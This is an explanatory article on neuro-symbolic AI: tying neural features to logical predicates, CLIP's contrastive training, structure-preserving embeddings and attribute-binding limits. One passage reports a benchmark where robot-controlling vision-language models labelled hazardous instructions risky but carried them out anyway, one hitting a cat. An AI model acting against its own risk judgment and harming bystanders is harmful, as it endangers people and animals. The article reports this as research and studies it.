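# Shared Representations for Neural and Symbolic Reasoning: Why Perceptual Features Are Hard to Tie to Logical Concepts

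## Features, symbols and the idea of a shared representation

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, with symbolic systems, which draw conclusions from explicit statements and rules. A neural network turns a photograph of a kitchen into a long list of numbers, while a symbolic system holds statements such as "the stove is hot". To combine the two, researchers have to connect the numbers with the statements. Some researchers hope to do this with a unified representation, a single form of description that learning and logic can both use without translation.

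### Feature vectors and similarity

A neural network represents an image or a text as a list of numbers called a feature vector, or embedding. Each number reflects a pattern the network learned to detect, but a single number rarely matches anything people have a word for. The network's representation space consists of all the vectors it can produce, together with a measure of how close any two of them are.

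The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v, the inner product, is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Only direction counts. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), for instance, have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

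Closeness in such a space means something only if training gave it a meaning. In a dual encoder, that meaning comes from captions. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, and another turns a text into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two networks together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each step of this method, called contrastive training, takes a batch of N images with their N texts and computes the similarity of every image to every text. This gives N real pairs and N² − N wrong ones. Both networks are then adjusted to make the real pairs more similar and the wrong ones less so. CLIP's batch size was 32,768, so each step compared 32,768 real pairs with about a billion wrong ones.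 Pictures of knives and texts about knives end up close together because that arrangement makes the right pairings easy to predict.

The exact objective matters for what "close" means here. If aᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i to text j, the training procedure computes the probability of the right text as

Pᵢ = exp(aᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(aᵢⱼ/τ)

and lowers the average of −log Pᵢ, then does the same with images and texts exchanged. The number τ, the temperature, sets how much small differences count, and in CLIP it settles at 0.01. At that value a lead of 0.05 in similarity makes one text about 148 times as probable as another. So the right caption only has to be closer than its rivals. It does not have to be close in any absolute sense, and usually it isn't. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) shows image vectors and text vectors in two separate clusters across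 several models, with matched pairs far apart.

This "modality gap" comes at least partly from the training objective, since it can appear even when both inputs are images. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) gave two networks identical starting weights and fed both of them images of handwritten digits. The two sets of vectors started in the same place, but at low temperature they separated almost at once. Mager and colleagues could shrink the gap by changing which wrong pairs the objective uses. Encoders of this type are still widely used. *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026) notes that they supply the visual part of recent multimodal language models such as Kimi 2.5. But the space that images and texts share in CLIP falls well short of a unified representation, even before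 logical concepts are considered.

### Predicates and a kitchen example

Symbolic systems begin from predicates. A predicate is a symbol that is true or false of an object or a group of objects, such as Sharp(x), "x is sharp". A symbolic definition is a formula that fixes when one predicate holds in terms of others. The running example is a definition of danger for a kitchen with a small child in it:

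Dangerous(x) if and only if Hot(x) or (Sharp(x) and WithinReach(x))

Four pictures go with it, each showing one object.

| Picture | Hot | Sharp | WithinReach | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot stove | true | false | true | true |
| Knife at the table's edge | false | true | true | true |
| Knife on a high shelf | false | true | false | false |
| Toy | false | false | true | false |

Each row is an interpretation, an assignment of truth values to the basic statements. Four statements about one object allow 16 interpretations. The definition is true in eight of them, called the satisfying interpretations, because once the first three values are fixed, only one value of Dangerous fits. Logic alone can't determine which of the eight describes the object in a given photograph, so perception has to.

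Safety researchers write down real household hazards in much the same way. In the benchmark *CAPSafe* (2026), whether an action is safe depends on properties of objects such as temperature, material and location. *HomeSafeBench* (2025) has a hazard category for harmful items within easy reach of a child. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) define harm in 91 simulated scenes with a few predicates, including whether one object rests on another, the state of a stove or door, and whether an object rests past a cabinet edge.

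A feature space that places pictures by overall appearance will group the four pictures wrongly, because pictures that look alike can differ in whether "dangerous" is true of them. The two knife pictures may show the same knife in much the same light, yet only the knife at the table's edge is dangerous. The stove is also dangerous, though it looks almost nothing like that knife.

Actual encoders do not always do this. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched large image collections for pairs that CLIP scored above 0.95 for similarity but a second network, trained only on images, scored below 0.6. It found many pairs that were visibly different. A benchmark that grew out of this work sorts such failures into nine kinds, including an object's state, which Hot depends on, and its position relative to other things, which WithinReach depends on. The benchmark uses the pairs on which the original CLIP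 did worst, so it can't be used to estimate how common the failures are. They can be reduced, since the extra training in *un²CLIP* (2025) improved several CLIP models on the same pairs.

Current models do even better when asked directly whether an instruction is risky. Ten of the twelve vision-language models that Chang and colleagues tested classified more than 87% of the hazardous instructions as risky. When the models controlled a robot arm, however, only two of the twelve refused in more than 70% of the hazardous episodes. One model classified closing a microwave door near a cat as risky, then closed the door and hit the cat. This gap may have several causes, but a correct verbal answer is at least poor evidence that the same concept of danger governs everything else the system does.

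### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

The difficulty seems just as serious in logic. If we replace Hot, Sharp and WithinReach with P, Q and R throughout the definition, every inference remains valid. Nothing in the formula ties P to heat. Harnad (1990) named this difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Harnad defines a symbol system as one that combines tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes, and whose results people can interpret as being about something. Harnad asked how that meaning could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

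Harnad's illustration is a person who has to learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary alone, where every entry leads to more Chinese. The task is very hard for someone who already has a first language, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it. Harnad thought it impossible for someone with no first language, and a purely symbolic model of the mind is in that position.

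The proposed solution builds symbols up from sensory input. Iconic representations are internal copies of the sensory pattern, good enough to tell one horse from another. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably separate horses from anything they could be confused with, and Harnad suggested that neural networks might learn them. These categories are given names, which can be combined to form new symbols. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded this way, then "zebra", defined as horse & stripes, is grounded too, and a person who has never seen a zebra could recognise one. Dangerous would likewise inherit its meaning from Hot, Sharp and WithinReach. The kitchen example is harder than the zebra because WithinReach depends on the knife's relation to a child and a table, which can't be determined from the knife's features.

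Harnad also rejected the idea of attaching cameras to a self-contained symbolic module. Harnad thought that picking out the things symbols refer to was nearly the whole problem of cognition, not a job for a peripheral device. In Harnad's hybrid, sensory representations constrain how the system manipulates symbols, which makes the paper an early argument for joining the two closely. A footnote limits the problem to models of the mind, a narrower scope than the paper's reputation suggests. Harnad held that an AI system that does its job with ungrounded symbols doesn't need intrinsic meaning, but expected grounding to improve performance in robotics and machine vision.

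According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Harnad argued in 2024 that contrastive training on images does not supply the missing link, because it only exchanges the Chinese/Chinese dictionary for a Chinese/image dictionary in which the images are themselves statistical codes. That objection concerns whether a system means anything by its symbols. A kitchen robot only needs to pass a weaker test from the 1990 paper, which is whether the system can pick out the objects its symbols refer to. Dual encoders go some way towards passing it, but they lack the other half of what Harnad requires, names that combine by rules into statements with a systematic meaning.

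### The case for one representation, and four obstacles

Most existing systems do not attempt a unified representation. Many convert the network's vectors into an intermediate representation, such as a program or a graph, that the logical part can process. In a modular system, a neural part passes discrete symbols or probabilities to a separate logical part.

In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey of 191 studies, Zhang and Sheng (2024) argue for a single shared representation. They argue that existing combinations each fit one task, so a new task requires retraining the network or rewriting the rules, and that every conversion between the two takes time and loses information. For example, a translator that outputs Sharp(knife) and WithinReach(knife) omits how far the blade sticks out over the table's edge, so a later rule that needs the distance cannot recover it. With one representation, whatever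 either side learned would be immediately available to the other. Zhang and Sheng also expect fixed logical rules to keep a network's concepts from drifting. They do not support these arguments with measurements, and losing information can also be an advantage, since a symbol is useful partly because it leaves detail out.

They name four obstacles. A unified representation would have to capture the structure of logic while keeping the patterns in the data, and the two knives show how these demands can conflict. Satisfying only one of them is easier. *High Quality Embeddings for Horn Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes training a network to place two logical statements close together when they unify, that is, when filling in their variables can make them identical. Sharp(x) then lies near Sharp(knife). These distances reflect the logic but contain no information about blades.

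A designer also has to work out what a concept has in common across types of data. Zhang and Sheng give the example of "dangerous". To put its image features and its symbolic definition in the same space, the designer first has to understand what makes them the same concept and then find a way to represent that spatially. In the kitchen, the stove and the knife are both dangerous because they could hurt a child, but neither photograph shows a child being hurt. Captions help only when they mention the danger, and a good caption such as "knife on a table" can leave it out.

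New knowledge also needs checking. Suppose the system learns that a glass hob can be hot without glowing. Its features for Hot must change and every conclusion about Dangerous must be updated to match, but its conclusion about the toy must stay the same. An engineer can check a change to a list of rules by reading the line that changed, but adjusting a vector space for one picture may also move the representations of many others. Zhang and Sheng therefore ask for explicit tests of reliability and consistency, and for a process that people can follow.

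The remaining obstacle is inference, because networks produce degrees while classical logic works with true and false. Suppose a network gives 0.6 for Sharp and 0.6 for WithinReach, and the object is cold. If the system accepts everything above 0.5 as true, the definition yields Dangerous. If it treats the numbers as probabilities of independent events and multiplies them, it gets 0.36, so the object is probably not dangerous. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that keeping a network's outputs between 0 and 1 does not settle which calculation is right or make the network carry it out. They count shared meaning between the neural and symbolic parts as one of the field's two major challenges, along with the amount of computation required, and warn that a network can satisfy every rule even when its symbols have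 the wrong meanings.

### How rare unified systems are

Zhang and Sheng sorted their 191 studies by whether a person can read whatever connects the network and the logic, and whether a person can follow how the system reaches its decision.

| Bridge between network and logic | Decision process | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Implicit | 74 |
| Partly explicit | Partly explicit | 110 |
| Fully explicit in only one of the two respects | | 3 |
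| Explicit | Explicit | 1 |
| None needed (unified representation) | Explicit | 3 |

All three studies in the last row build on Logical Neural Networks, a method in which each neuron stands for part of a logical formula.

The figure of three counts only systems that are both unified and fully explicit. Zhang and Sheng describe two more that need no bridge, one that calculates with high-dimensional vectors as if they were symbols and one that runs symbolic programs inside a neural network. They place both in less explainable classes, the vector system in the table's first row and the neural program runner in its third, because a person cannot readily follow their decisions. In *Bridging the Gap*, a companion survey of the same studies, Zhang and Sheng (2024) asked only whether the representation space can hold neural and symbolic forms together, and found these two systems and the original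 Logical Neural Network. The two lists together contain five works. Zhang and Sheng acknowledge that their search, which ended in February 2024, may have missed some, but unified systems would still be a very small share of the field.

Two of the three studies in the top class also used easier inputs than photographs. The system in one learns rules from a database of facts, and the system in the other fills in missing entries in such a database. The facts were already symbols, so neither system had to learn what a dangerous object looks like.

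## What a vector space must preserve for logic to work in it

If vectors are to take the place of logical formulas, calculating with the vectors has to lead to the same conclusions as reasoning with the formulas. A map into a representation space is structure-preserving if each logical relation or operation corresponds to one fixed geometric or algebraic one. For a map e that turns formulas into vectors, this means

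φ entails ψ exactly when e(φ) ≤ e(ψ)

e(φ and ψ) = e(φ) ∘ e(ψ)

e(not φ) = n(e(φ))

where ≤ is some relation between vectors, ∘ is some way of combining two vectors and n is some operation on a single vector. The designer may choose all three freely, but they have to be the same for every formula.

### Entailment, conjunction and negation

One formula entails another if the second is true in every interpretation that makes the first true. "Sharp and WithinReach" entails Sharp, but Sharp does not entail "Sharp and WithinReach". A geometric relation that represents entailment therefore cannot be symmetric. This rules out cosine similarity, since cos(u, v) always equals cos(v, u).

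For conjunction, the vector for "A and B" must be below both A and B in the ordering, and above anything else that is below both. Repeating a statement must also make no difference. Addition, the most obvious way to combine vectors, breaks this rule. If Sharp is (1, 0) and Hot is (0, 1), then "Sharp and Hot" becomes (1, 1), but "Sharp and Sharp and Hot" becomes (2, 1). The two formulas mean the same thing, but their vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.95.

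Negating a concept twice must return the original concept, and negation must reverse entailments. If being a knife entails being sharp, then not being sharp must entail not being a knife. If the vector v represents "sharp", using −v for "not sharp" meets the first requirement but represents the concept poorly. A toy whose vector is at right angles to v is not sharp, yet it is no closer to −v than to v. Representing concepts as regions instead of single vectors avoids some of these difficulties.

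### Formulas as lists of satisfying interpretations

A simple map meets all three conditions exactly. The space has one axis for every interpretation, and a formula's vector has a 1 on an axis if the formula is true in that interpretation and a 0 if it is false. One formula then entails another exactly when no entry of its vector exceeds the matching entry of the other's. Conjunction multiplies matching entries, and negation subtracts each entry from 1.

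The kitchen example, with its four statements about one object, needs 16 axes. The vector for the definition of Dangerous has eight 1s. Multiplying it by the vector for Hot leaves four 1s, all on axes where Dangerous is true, so the definition and Hot together entail Dangerous. Multiplying it by the vector for Sharp also leaves four 1s, but one is on the axis for the knife on the high shelf, which is not dangerous, so the definition and Sharp together do not entail Dangerous.

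The drawback is that every new statement doubles the number of axes, so 30 statements need more than a billion. A practical system can use only some of the interpretations, as Casavecchia, Paparella and Serrentino (2025) do in *Vector space embeddings of modal logic formulas*. Modal logic adds operators for "necessarily" and "possibly", and its interpretations, called Kripke models, consist of several possible worlds with links between them. The method starts from three random formulas and three random models. It then adds one of each at a time, replacing models or formulas until every pair of models differs in the truth value of at least one formula.

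Casavecchia and colleagues measure the similarity of two formulas by dividing the number of models that satisfy both by the number that satisfy whichever formula has fewer. In the kitchen example, "Sharp and WithinReach" holds in 4 of the 16 interpretations and Sharp holds in 8, including those 4, so their similarity is 4/4, or 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.71. A value of 1 means that the formula with fewer models entails the other. If the two formulas also have the same number of models, they entail each other, and a program can use this to look for a shorter formula with the same meaning.

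Casavecchia and colleagues call the test a heuristic because a "yes" holds only for the models in the selection, and some model outside it may satisfy the first formula but not the second. A "no" is certain, since the selection contains a counterexample.

Within those limits, the space preserves entailment by construction, but it uses no perceptual data. Every coordinate comes from checking a formula against a mathematical structure, and photographs have no vectors in the space. Renaming Hot as P would not change any vector, so the space does not solve the grounding problem that Harnad described. To use the space in a kitchen, a system would still need a network that assigns each photograph to one of the 16 axes.

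### Predicates with several arguments, variables and quantifiers

So far WithinReach has been a property of one object, but it is actually a relation between an object and a person. WithinReach(knife, child) and WithinReach(child, knife) are different statements, so the space has to preserve the order of the arguments. *Embedding Tarskian Semantics in Vector Spaces* (Sato, 2017) gives each object its own axis, so object i becomes a vector eᵢ with a 1 in position i and 0s elsewhere. A predicate with k arguments becomes an array with k dimensions, as *Tensor Product Representations of Subregular Formal Languages* (2019) explains in summarizing the method. For two arguments the array is a matrix W, whose entry in row i and column j is 1 if the predicate holds of objects i and j in that order, and 0 otherwise. The product eᵢᵀ W eⱼ equals that entry, which is the truth value.

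Logic also requires a variable that appears twice to stand for the same object both times. If a kitchen contains only a sharp knife out of reach on a high shelf and a blunt toy within reach, then "something is sharp" and "something is within reach" are both true, but "something is sharp and within reach" is false. The calculation therefore has to combine the two predicates for each object before it summarises the whole kitchen.

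The method of summarizing a set of objects has to match the quantifier. "Everything here is safe" is false if even one object is dangerous. Averaging fails because, with safe objects scored 1 and dangerous ones 0, a set of 999 safe objects and one dangerous one would score 0.999. Taking the lowest safety score works for this statement, as does taking the highest danger score for "something here is dangerous".

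Sato's vectors meet these requirements exactly for a finite set of objects, but they don't preserve perceptual similarity. The vectors for any two objects are at right angles, so one knife's vector is no more similar to another knife's than to a stove's.

Guha (2014), in *Towards a Model Theory for Distributed Representations*, allows objects to be points anywhere in the space, so similar objects can be close together. A two-place predicate is a direction in some of the dimensions, and it holds of two objects if the vector from the first to the second, restricted to those dimensions, points in that direction. Two vectors in the same direction add up to a longer vector in that direction, so every such predicate is transitive, even if no axiom in the logic requires it. For example, if the knife touches the table and the table touches the wall, then in this model the knife must also touch the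 wall.

### When a network encodes a knowledge base

Someone has to specify what a neural network's states mean, because the network does not have one axis per interpretation. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) offers a general way to do this. It covers what it takes for a network to encode a knowledge base L, which is a set of logical sentences.

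A state x of the network is a list of the values of its neurons. An encoding map i assigns to each state a set of interpretations i(x). The set X_inf contains the states that the network settles into or keeps returning to, which the framework treats as its stable states. An aggregation function Agg, in practice union or intersection, then combines the sets of interpretations from those states into one:

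M_N = Agg({i(x) : x in X_inf})

Let M_L be the set of interpretations that satisfy L. The network is a "neural model" of L if M_N is not empty and is a subset of M_L. A neural model is a "semantic encoding" of L if L entails another set of sentences L′ exactly when M_N is a subset of M_L′. The usual way to prove this is to show that M_N = M_L.

A network can be a neural model of a definition without being a semantic encoding of it. Suppose a network settles into the state "cold, blunt, within reach, not dangerous" whatever kitchen photograph it receives. This state correctly describes the toy and satisfies the definition of Dangerous, so the network is a neural model of the definition. It is not a semantic encoding, because its only interpretation also satisfies "nothing is dangerous", which the definition does not entail. The network always satisfies the definition, but it cannot identify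 dangerous objects.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez illustrate the full definition with two neurons, A and B. Each has a bias of 2 and connects to itself with weight −1 and to the other with weight −1.5. At each step, a neuron adds its bias to the weighted values it receives, and takes the value 1 if the total is at least 0 and 0 otherwise.

| State (A, B) | Total for A | Total for B | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
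| (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | (0, 0) |

The network ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1) from any starting point, so these two states make up X_inf even though neither is a fixed point. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see in one orientation and then the other. If 1 means true and 0 means false, (0, 0) stands for "both false" and (1, 1) for "both true". Their union contains exactly the interpretations that satisfy "A if and only if B", so the network is a semantic encoding of that sentence. Intersection would be the wrong choice because no interpretation makes A and B both true and both false.

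Odense and d'Avila Garcez show that many existing methods fit this framework, including some that share few techniques. The framework does not cover methods that store a sentence's symbols in the network instead of the interpretations that make the sentence true. One example is tensor product variable binding, Paul Smolensky's 1990 method for binding symbols to roles.

### One neuron per statement, or a pattern across many

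The two-neuron network gives each basic statement its own neuron, which is easy to interpret and works for a fixed list of statements. In first-order logic, which uses predicates, variables and quantifiers, the list soon becomes unmanageable. A two-place predicate over 100 objects already produces 10,000 basic statements. If the objects are all the photographs a camera could take, there are far more statements than any network could have neurons. First-order logic also allows infinitely many objects, which makes one neuron per statement impossible in principle.

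In a distributed encoding, some neurons specify which objects a statement is about, and others give its truth value. Odense and d'Avila Garcez work through a case with four objects, a, b, c and d, and two predicates, R₁ and R₂. Under the rules, R₁ is true of a, b and c and false of d, and R₂ always agrees with R₁. Four neurons cover the eight statements that apply one predicate to one object. Two input neurons identify the object, with (1, 1) for a, (1, 0) for b, (0, 1) for c and (0, 0) for d. Two output neurons give the truth values of R₁ and R₂, and both turn on if at least one input is on.

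Each stable state of this network describes one object and leaves the other three unspecified. Intersection is now the right way to combine the states, because the network as a whole represents the interpretations that agree with all four states. Only one interpretation does, and it is also the only one that satisfies the rules.

The same scheme extends to images. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025), a later overview, describes a network that receives two pictures of handwritten digits and has one output neuron for "the first is smaller than the second". The pixels specify the objects, so the network can assign a truth value to any pair of pictures, including pairs it has never received. This brings logic and perception closer together than the earlier examples do, because the variables range over the pictures themselves. Whether the output neuron correctly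 represents "smaller than" depends on training.

### Why an unrestricted map proves nothing

All of this relies on the encoding map, but the definition puts so few limits on the map that a network can meet it trivially. If a network has one stable state, the map can send that state to the set of interpretations that satisfy any chosen knowledge base, and the network then encodes that knowledge base by definition. A network that gives the same output for every photograph could therefore encode the definition of Dangerous or the rules of chess, depending on the map chosen.

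In the philosophy of mind, Hilary Putnam argued that any physical system carries out any computation if we can freely choose how to match its physical states to computational states. John Searle gave the example that the wall behind him would then be running WordStar, an early word processor. If so, saying that the brain computes explains nothing about it.

The replies, three of which d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe, all limit the matching. Oron Shagrir requires the relevant physical states to carry information about the outside world. Marcin Miłkowski requires the parts of the system to relate to one another as the parts of the computation do. Nicholas Shea looks for a computation that helps the organism achieve something. D'Avila Garcez and Odense favour an approach close to Shea's, in which an encoding is worth having if it affects how well the network learns its data. They add that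 nobody has yet produced general conditions for this.

David Chalmers replies that the causal relations between a system's parts must mirror the steps of the computation. Researchers can test this in neural networks by running a network on one input, replacing part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and checking whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this test too becomes trivial if the map from network to algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated. It proves that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, provided that, among other assumptions, no layer loses information about the input.

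Besides the proof, Sutter and colleagues ran experiments. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Using complicated maps, they could match an algorithm for this task perfectly to language models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so the match came from the maps. With linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the space, a near-perfect match appeared only after full training.

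Simple maps also have a drawback, because some networks store information in ways that a linear map cannot detect. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. The proof guarantees that a matching map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs, so researchers can still test for both.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, likewise hold that a network carries out an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. They also use three tests of whether an internal state represents something. A state represents Sharp only if it carries information about sharpness, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. No state can pass the last test if any map is allowed. If a photograph of a spoon puts the network into the state for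 Sharp, a researcher can always redraw the map so that the state means something else, and the network never makes a mistake.

The claim that a network and a logical definition share the meaning of "dangerous" has little content unless the map between them is restricted. The most convincing evidence would come from a simple map, fixed in advance and tested on new photographs.

### Rules in the weights, the architecture or the loss

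Once there is an acceptable map, the rules still have to get into the network. D'Avila Garcez and Odense call it strong encoding when a designer sets the weights by hand. The definition of Dangerous needs only one hidden neuron h, using the same threshold as before:

h = 1 if Sharp + WithinReach − 2 ≥ 0, otherwise 0

Dangerous = 1 if Hot + h − 1 ≥ 0, otherwise 0

With its three inputs held fixed, this network settles into eight states, one for each of the eight satisfying interpretations, so it encodes the definition exactly. Further training may well preserve the relevant rules, but the mathematics does not guarantee it. For example, if training changes the −2 to −1, being within reach is enough to turn h on, and the network labels the toy dangerous.

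Hard encoding builds a rule into the architecture, so that it holds for any setting of the weights. Many classifiers end in a step that selects the class with the highest score, which enforces the rule that exactly one class is true. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, approximately enforce the rule that a picture containing a cat still contains one when the cat moves sideways. Such rules are permanent but tend to be general. In the kitchen example, a designer could freeze the two formulas above as the network's last layers. Dangerous would then always follow from Hot, Sharp and WithinReach, but the values that earlier layers supply for those three could still represent anything.

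An architecture can also match a logic without being designed to. Researchers have proved that formulas of first-order logic, extended with a quantifier for "more than half", can describe what transformers, the architecture behind current language models, compute. These formulas describe which token, or piece of text, is at which position. Using them to make a statement about danger in a kitchen would also require a map from the tokens to actual kitchens.

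Most recent methods use soft encoding, which adds the rules to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Typically the network outputs a probability for each statement, and the added term is −log of the probability that the rules hold. Other methods replace probabilities with degrees of truth and combine them with t-norms, functions that extend "and" to numbers between 0 and 1. A network trained this way fits the rules poorly at first and improves with training, whereas one with hand-set weights satisfies them from the start but may violate them after further training. If the data contradict a rule, training reaches a compromise between the two.

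In the best case, adding the rule to training would eliminate the networks that break it and leave the relative chances of the others unchanged. If half of the training runs on the data alone would produce a network that breaks the rule, adding the rule would then double the chance of getting the correct network. D'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that real training may not work this way, because an extra term can change the loss unpredictably and even make the correct solution harder to reach.

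A soft rule also leaves open which of its statements should change. Suppose an object is certainly cold, and the network gives 0.6 for Sharp, 0.6 for WithinReach and 0.9 for Dangerous. If the statements are independent, the definition holds with probability 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.1, or about 0.39. Lowering Dangerous to 0.1 raises this to 0.61. Raising Sharp and WithinReach to 1 raises it to 0.9, whatever the photograph shows. The second change satisfies the rule better, but if the object is a toy, it teaches the network the wrong meaning of Sharp. Researchers call this kind of error a reasoning shortcut.

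## Why one vector per scene loses which property belongs to which object

A kitchen photograph usually shows several objects, and the definition of Dangerous only works if the system can tell which of them is sharp and which is within reach. Representing which property belongs to which object is called binding. Binding is hard for dual encoders such as CLIP, because they represent a whole scene with one vector. In a typical test, the model is given a picture of a red car and a blue dog and has to choose between the captions "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog". Both captions contain the same words, so recognising the colours and objects is not enough to choose the right one.

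### Why adding word vectors fails

Suppose a text encoder adds up one vector for each word and ignores "a" and "and". Let red be (1, −1), blue (1, 1), car (2, 1) and dog (1, 2). Then

red + car + blue + dog = (5, 3)

blue + car + red + dog = (5, 3)

The particular numbers don't matter. Addition gives the same result in any order, so no choice of word vectors can separate the two captions.

A good image encoder can't make up for this. Let i be the picture's vector, t the vector of the right caption and t′ the vector of the swapped one. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, calls the difference between the two scores the binding margin:

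M = i · t − i · t′ = i · (t − t′)

The model chooses correctly when M is positive. If t = t′, M is 0 for every picture and the model can only guess. If instead the image encoder ignores pairing, the picture of a red car and a blue dog gets the same vector as the picture of a blue car and a red dog. The model then chooses the same caption for both, so it gets at most one of them right.

The encoder also has to work out which adjective goes with which noun, because sensitivity to word order is not enough to tell a paraphrase from a different scene. "A blue dog and a red car" means the same as the original caption, so their vectors should be close. The swapped caption has exactly the same words but describes a different scene, so its vector should be farther away.

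CLIP's text encoder is a transformer that takes word order into account, so its design does not force it to add word vectors. But when CLIP matches captions to pictures, it behaves much as if the encoder did add them. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but Not Uni-modally*, gave CLIP pictures of two objects, along with the correct caption and one that swapped the objects' properties. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP chose the correct caption 56% of the time for computer-generated shapes, and 51% and 50% of the time for two sets of computer-generated animals.

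### The argument that no arrangement of vectors can work

Those scores could simply reflect poor training. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) asked more generally whether any arrangement of pictures and texts would be good enough if the encoders could place each one anywhere on a sphere of unit vectors. They set four conditions for an arrangement to meet.

| Condition | Main requirements |
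|---|---|
| Content | A picture is closer to the names of objects it shows than to the names of absent objects. Two pictures of the same object stay more similar than pictures of different objects, even if its colour or position changes. |
| Attribute binding | A picture of a red car is closer to "red" than a picture of a blue car is. Pictures with swapped attributes do not have the same vector. |
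| Spatial relations | Pictures with the same objects in different places have different vectors, and sharing a location or relation makes pictures more similar. |
| Negation | "Not a chair" is far from "chair" and from pictures of chairs. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are more similar than "chair" and "penguin". |

According to the abstract, no such space can meet any two of these conditions at once, but the proofs show only that the content condition conflicts with each of the other three.

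The argument starts with a superposition lemma about pictures of two objects. Let e₁, e₂, …, e_M be the vectors for pictures of single objects, and let v be the vector for a picture that shows objects 1 and 2. Kang and colleagues choose the unit vector v that maximises

v · e₁ + v · e₂ − (v · e₃ + … + v · e_M)

so that v is close to the objects shown and far from all others. The same quantity can be written as

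v · (2e₁ + 2e₂ − Σⱼ eⱼ)

where the sum runs over all M objects. If that sum is about zero, the best v points in the direction of e₁ + e₂. The vector for a scene is then the sum of its objects' vectors, scaled to length 1.

The binding lemma adds colours. A picture of a red car must stay close to other pictures of cars, so its vector is the car vector plus a small shift. Kang and colleagues assume that the shift points along the text vector for "red":

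i(red car) = (1 − δ) · car + p · red

Here δ is a small number, and p is whatever makes the length 1. It depends only on δ and on the angle between car and red. If car and dog are at the same angle to red, p is the same for both, and a similar number q works for blue. Adding the objects gives

i(red car) + i(blue dog) = (1 − δ)(car + dog) + p · red + q · blue

i(blue car) + i(red dog) = (1 − δ)(car + dog) + p · red + q · blue

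The two scenes get the same vector, which violates the binding condition.

The proof relies on several assumptions that the conditions do not require. The content condition requires only that objects in the picture score higher than absent ones, and many vectors satisfy that. The proof uses only the v that maximises the difference, which rules out vectors that record the binding but give a slightly smaller difference. The claim that the object vectors sum to about zero is also doubtful. Kang and colleagues justify it on the grounds that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are spread out symmetrically, but 100 random unit vectors typically add up to a vector of length about 10. The sum is zero if the vectors are perfectly balanced, an arrangement that the paper uses later for negation. This problem matters less for binding, because the collapse follows as long as the scene vector is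 determined by the sum of its objects' vectors.

The assumption about the shift is the most important. The binding condition requires the shift for a red car to have some component along "red", but the rest of it could point anywhere. If part of the shift were unique to red cars, the two sums would differ. When Kang and colleagues simulated this by adding random noise to the shifts, the two scene vectors stayed almost parallel. That would make them hard to tell apart in practice, but the condition rules out only vectors that are exactly parallel.

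The other two conflicts also depend on choosing the best vector. For spatial relations, the proof uses a picture that has the same object locations as a second picture and the same left-right relation as a third. The first picture should be more similar to both than to an unrelated arrangement of the same objects, but in the proof, raising one similarity lowers the other by the same amount. For negation, the best vector for "not a chair" is the exact opposite of the vector for "chair". "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are then only as similar as "chair" and "penguin", although countless pictures contain neither object. Researchers have tried to improve how CLIP handles negation by retraining it on negated captions.

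### Keeping a vector for every patch and word

Kang and colleagues' remedy is to drop the single vector. CLIP's image encoder computes a vector for each small patch of the picture, and its text encoder computes one for each token. The usual score uses only one summary vector from each side. The new method computes the cosine similarity of every token vector to every patch vector, which gives a map of 30 rows and 197 columns. The words "red" and "car" have separate rows, and different parts of the picture have separate columns.

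Words such as "left of" and "not" don't look like anything in a picture, so the method replaces their rows with fixed random patterns, one for each meaning. A small network with two convolutional layers then learns to turn the map into a score. It needs only about 20,000 training examples, and CLIP stays unchanged.

The table shows accuracy in percent. NegCLIP is a version of CLIP that other researchers fine-tuned with swapped captions as wrong answers. The similarity map here is the version trained on photographs.

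| Benchmark | Tests | CLIP | NegCLIP | Similarity map | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-bind | Binding, generated shapes | 20.2 | 21.8 | 39.9 | 25 |
| Natural Colors | Binding, object colours | 63.1 | 79.2 | 95.7 | 50 |
| VG-Attribution | Binding, photographs | 61.8 | 72.4 | 68.1 | 50 |
| WhatsUp | Spatial relations | 30.5 | 33.2 | 63.7 | 25 |
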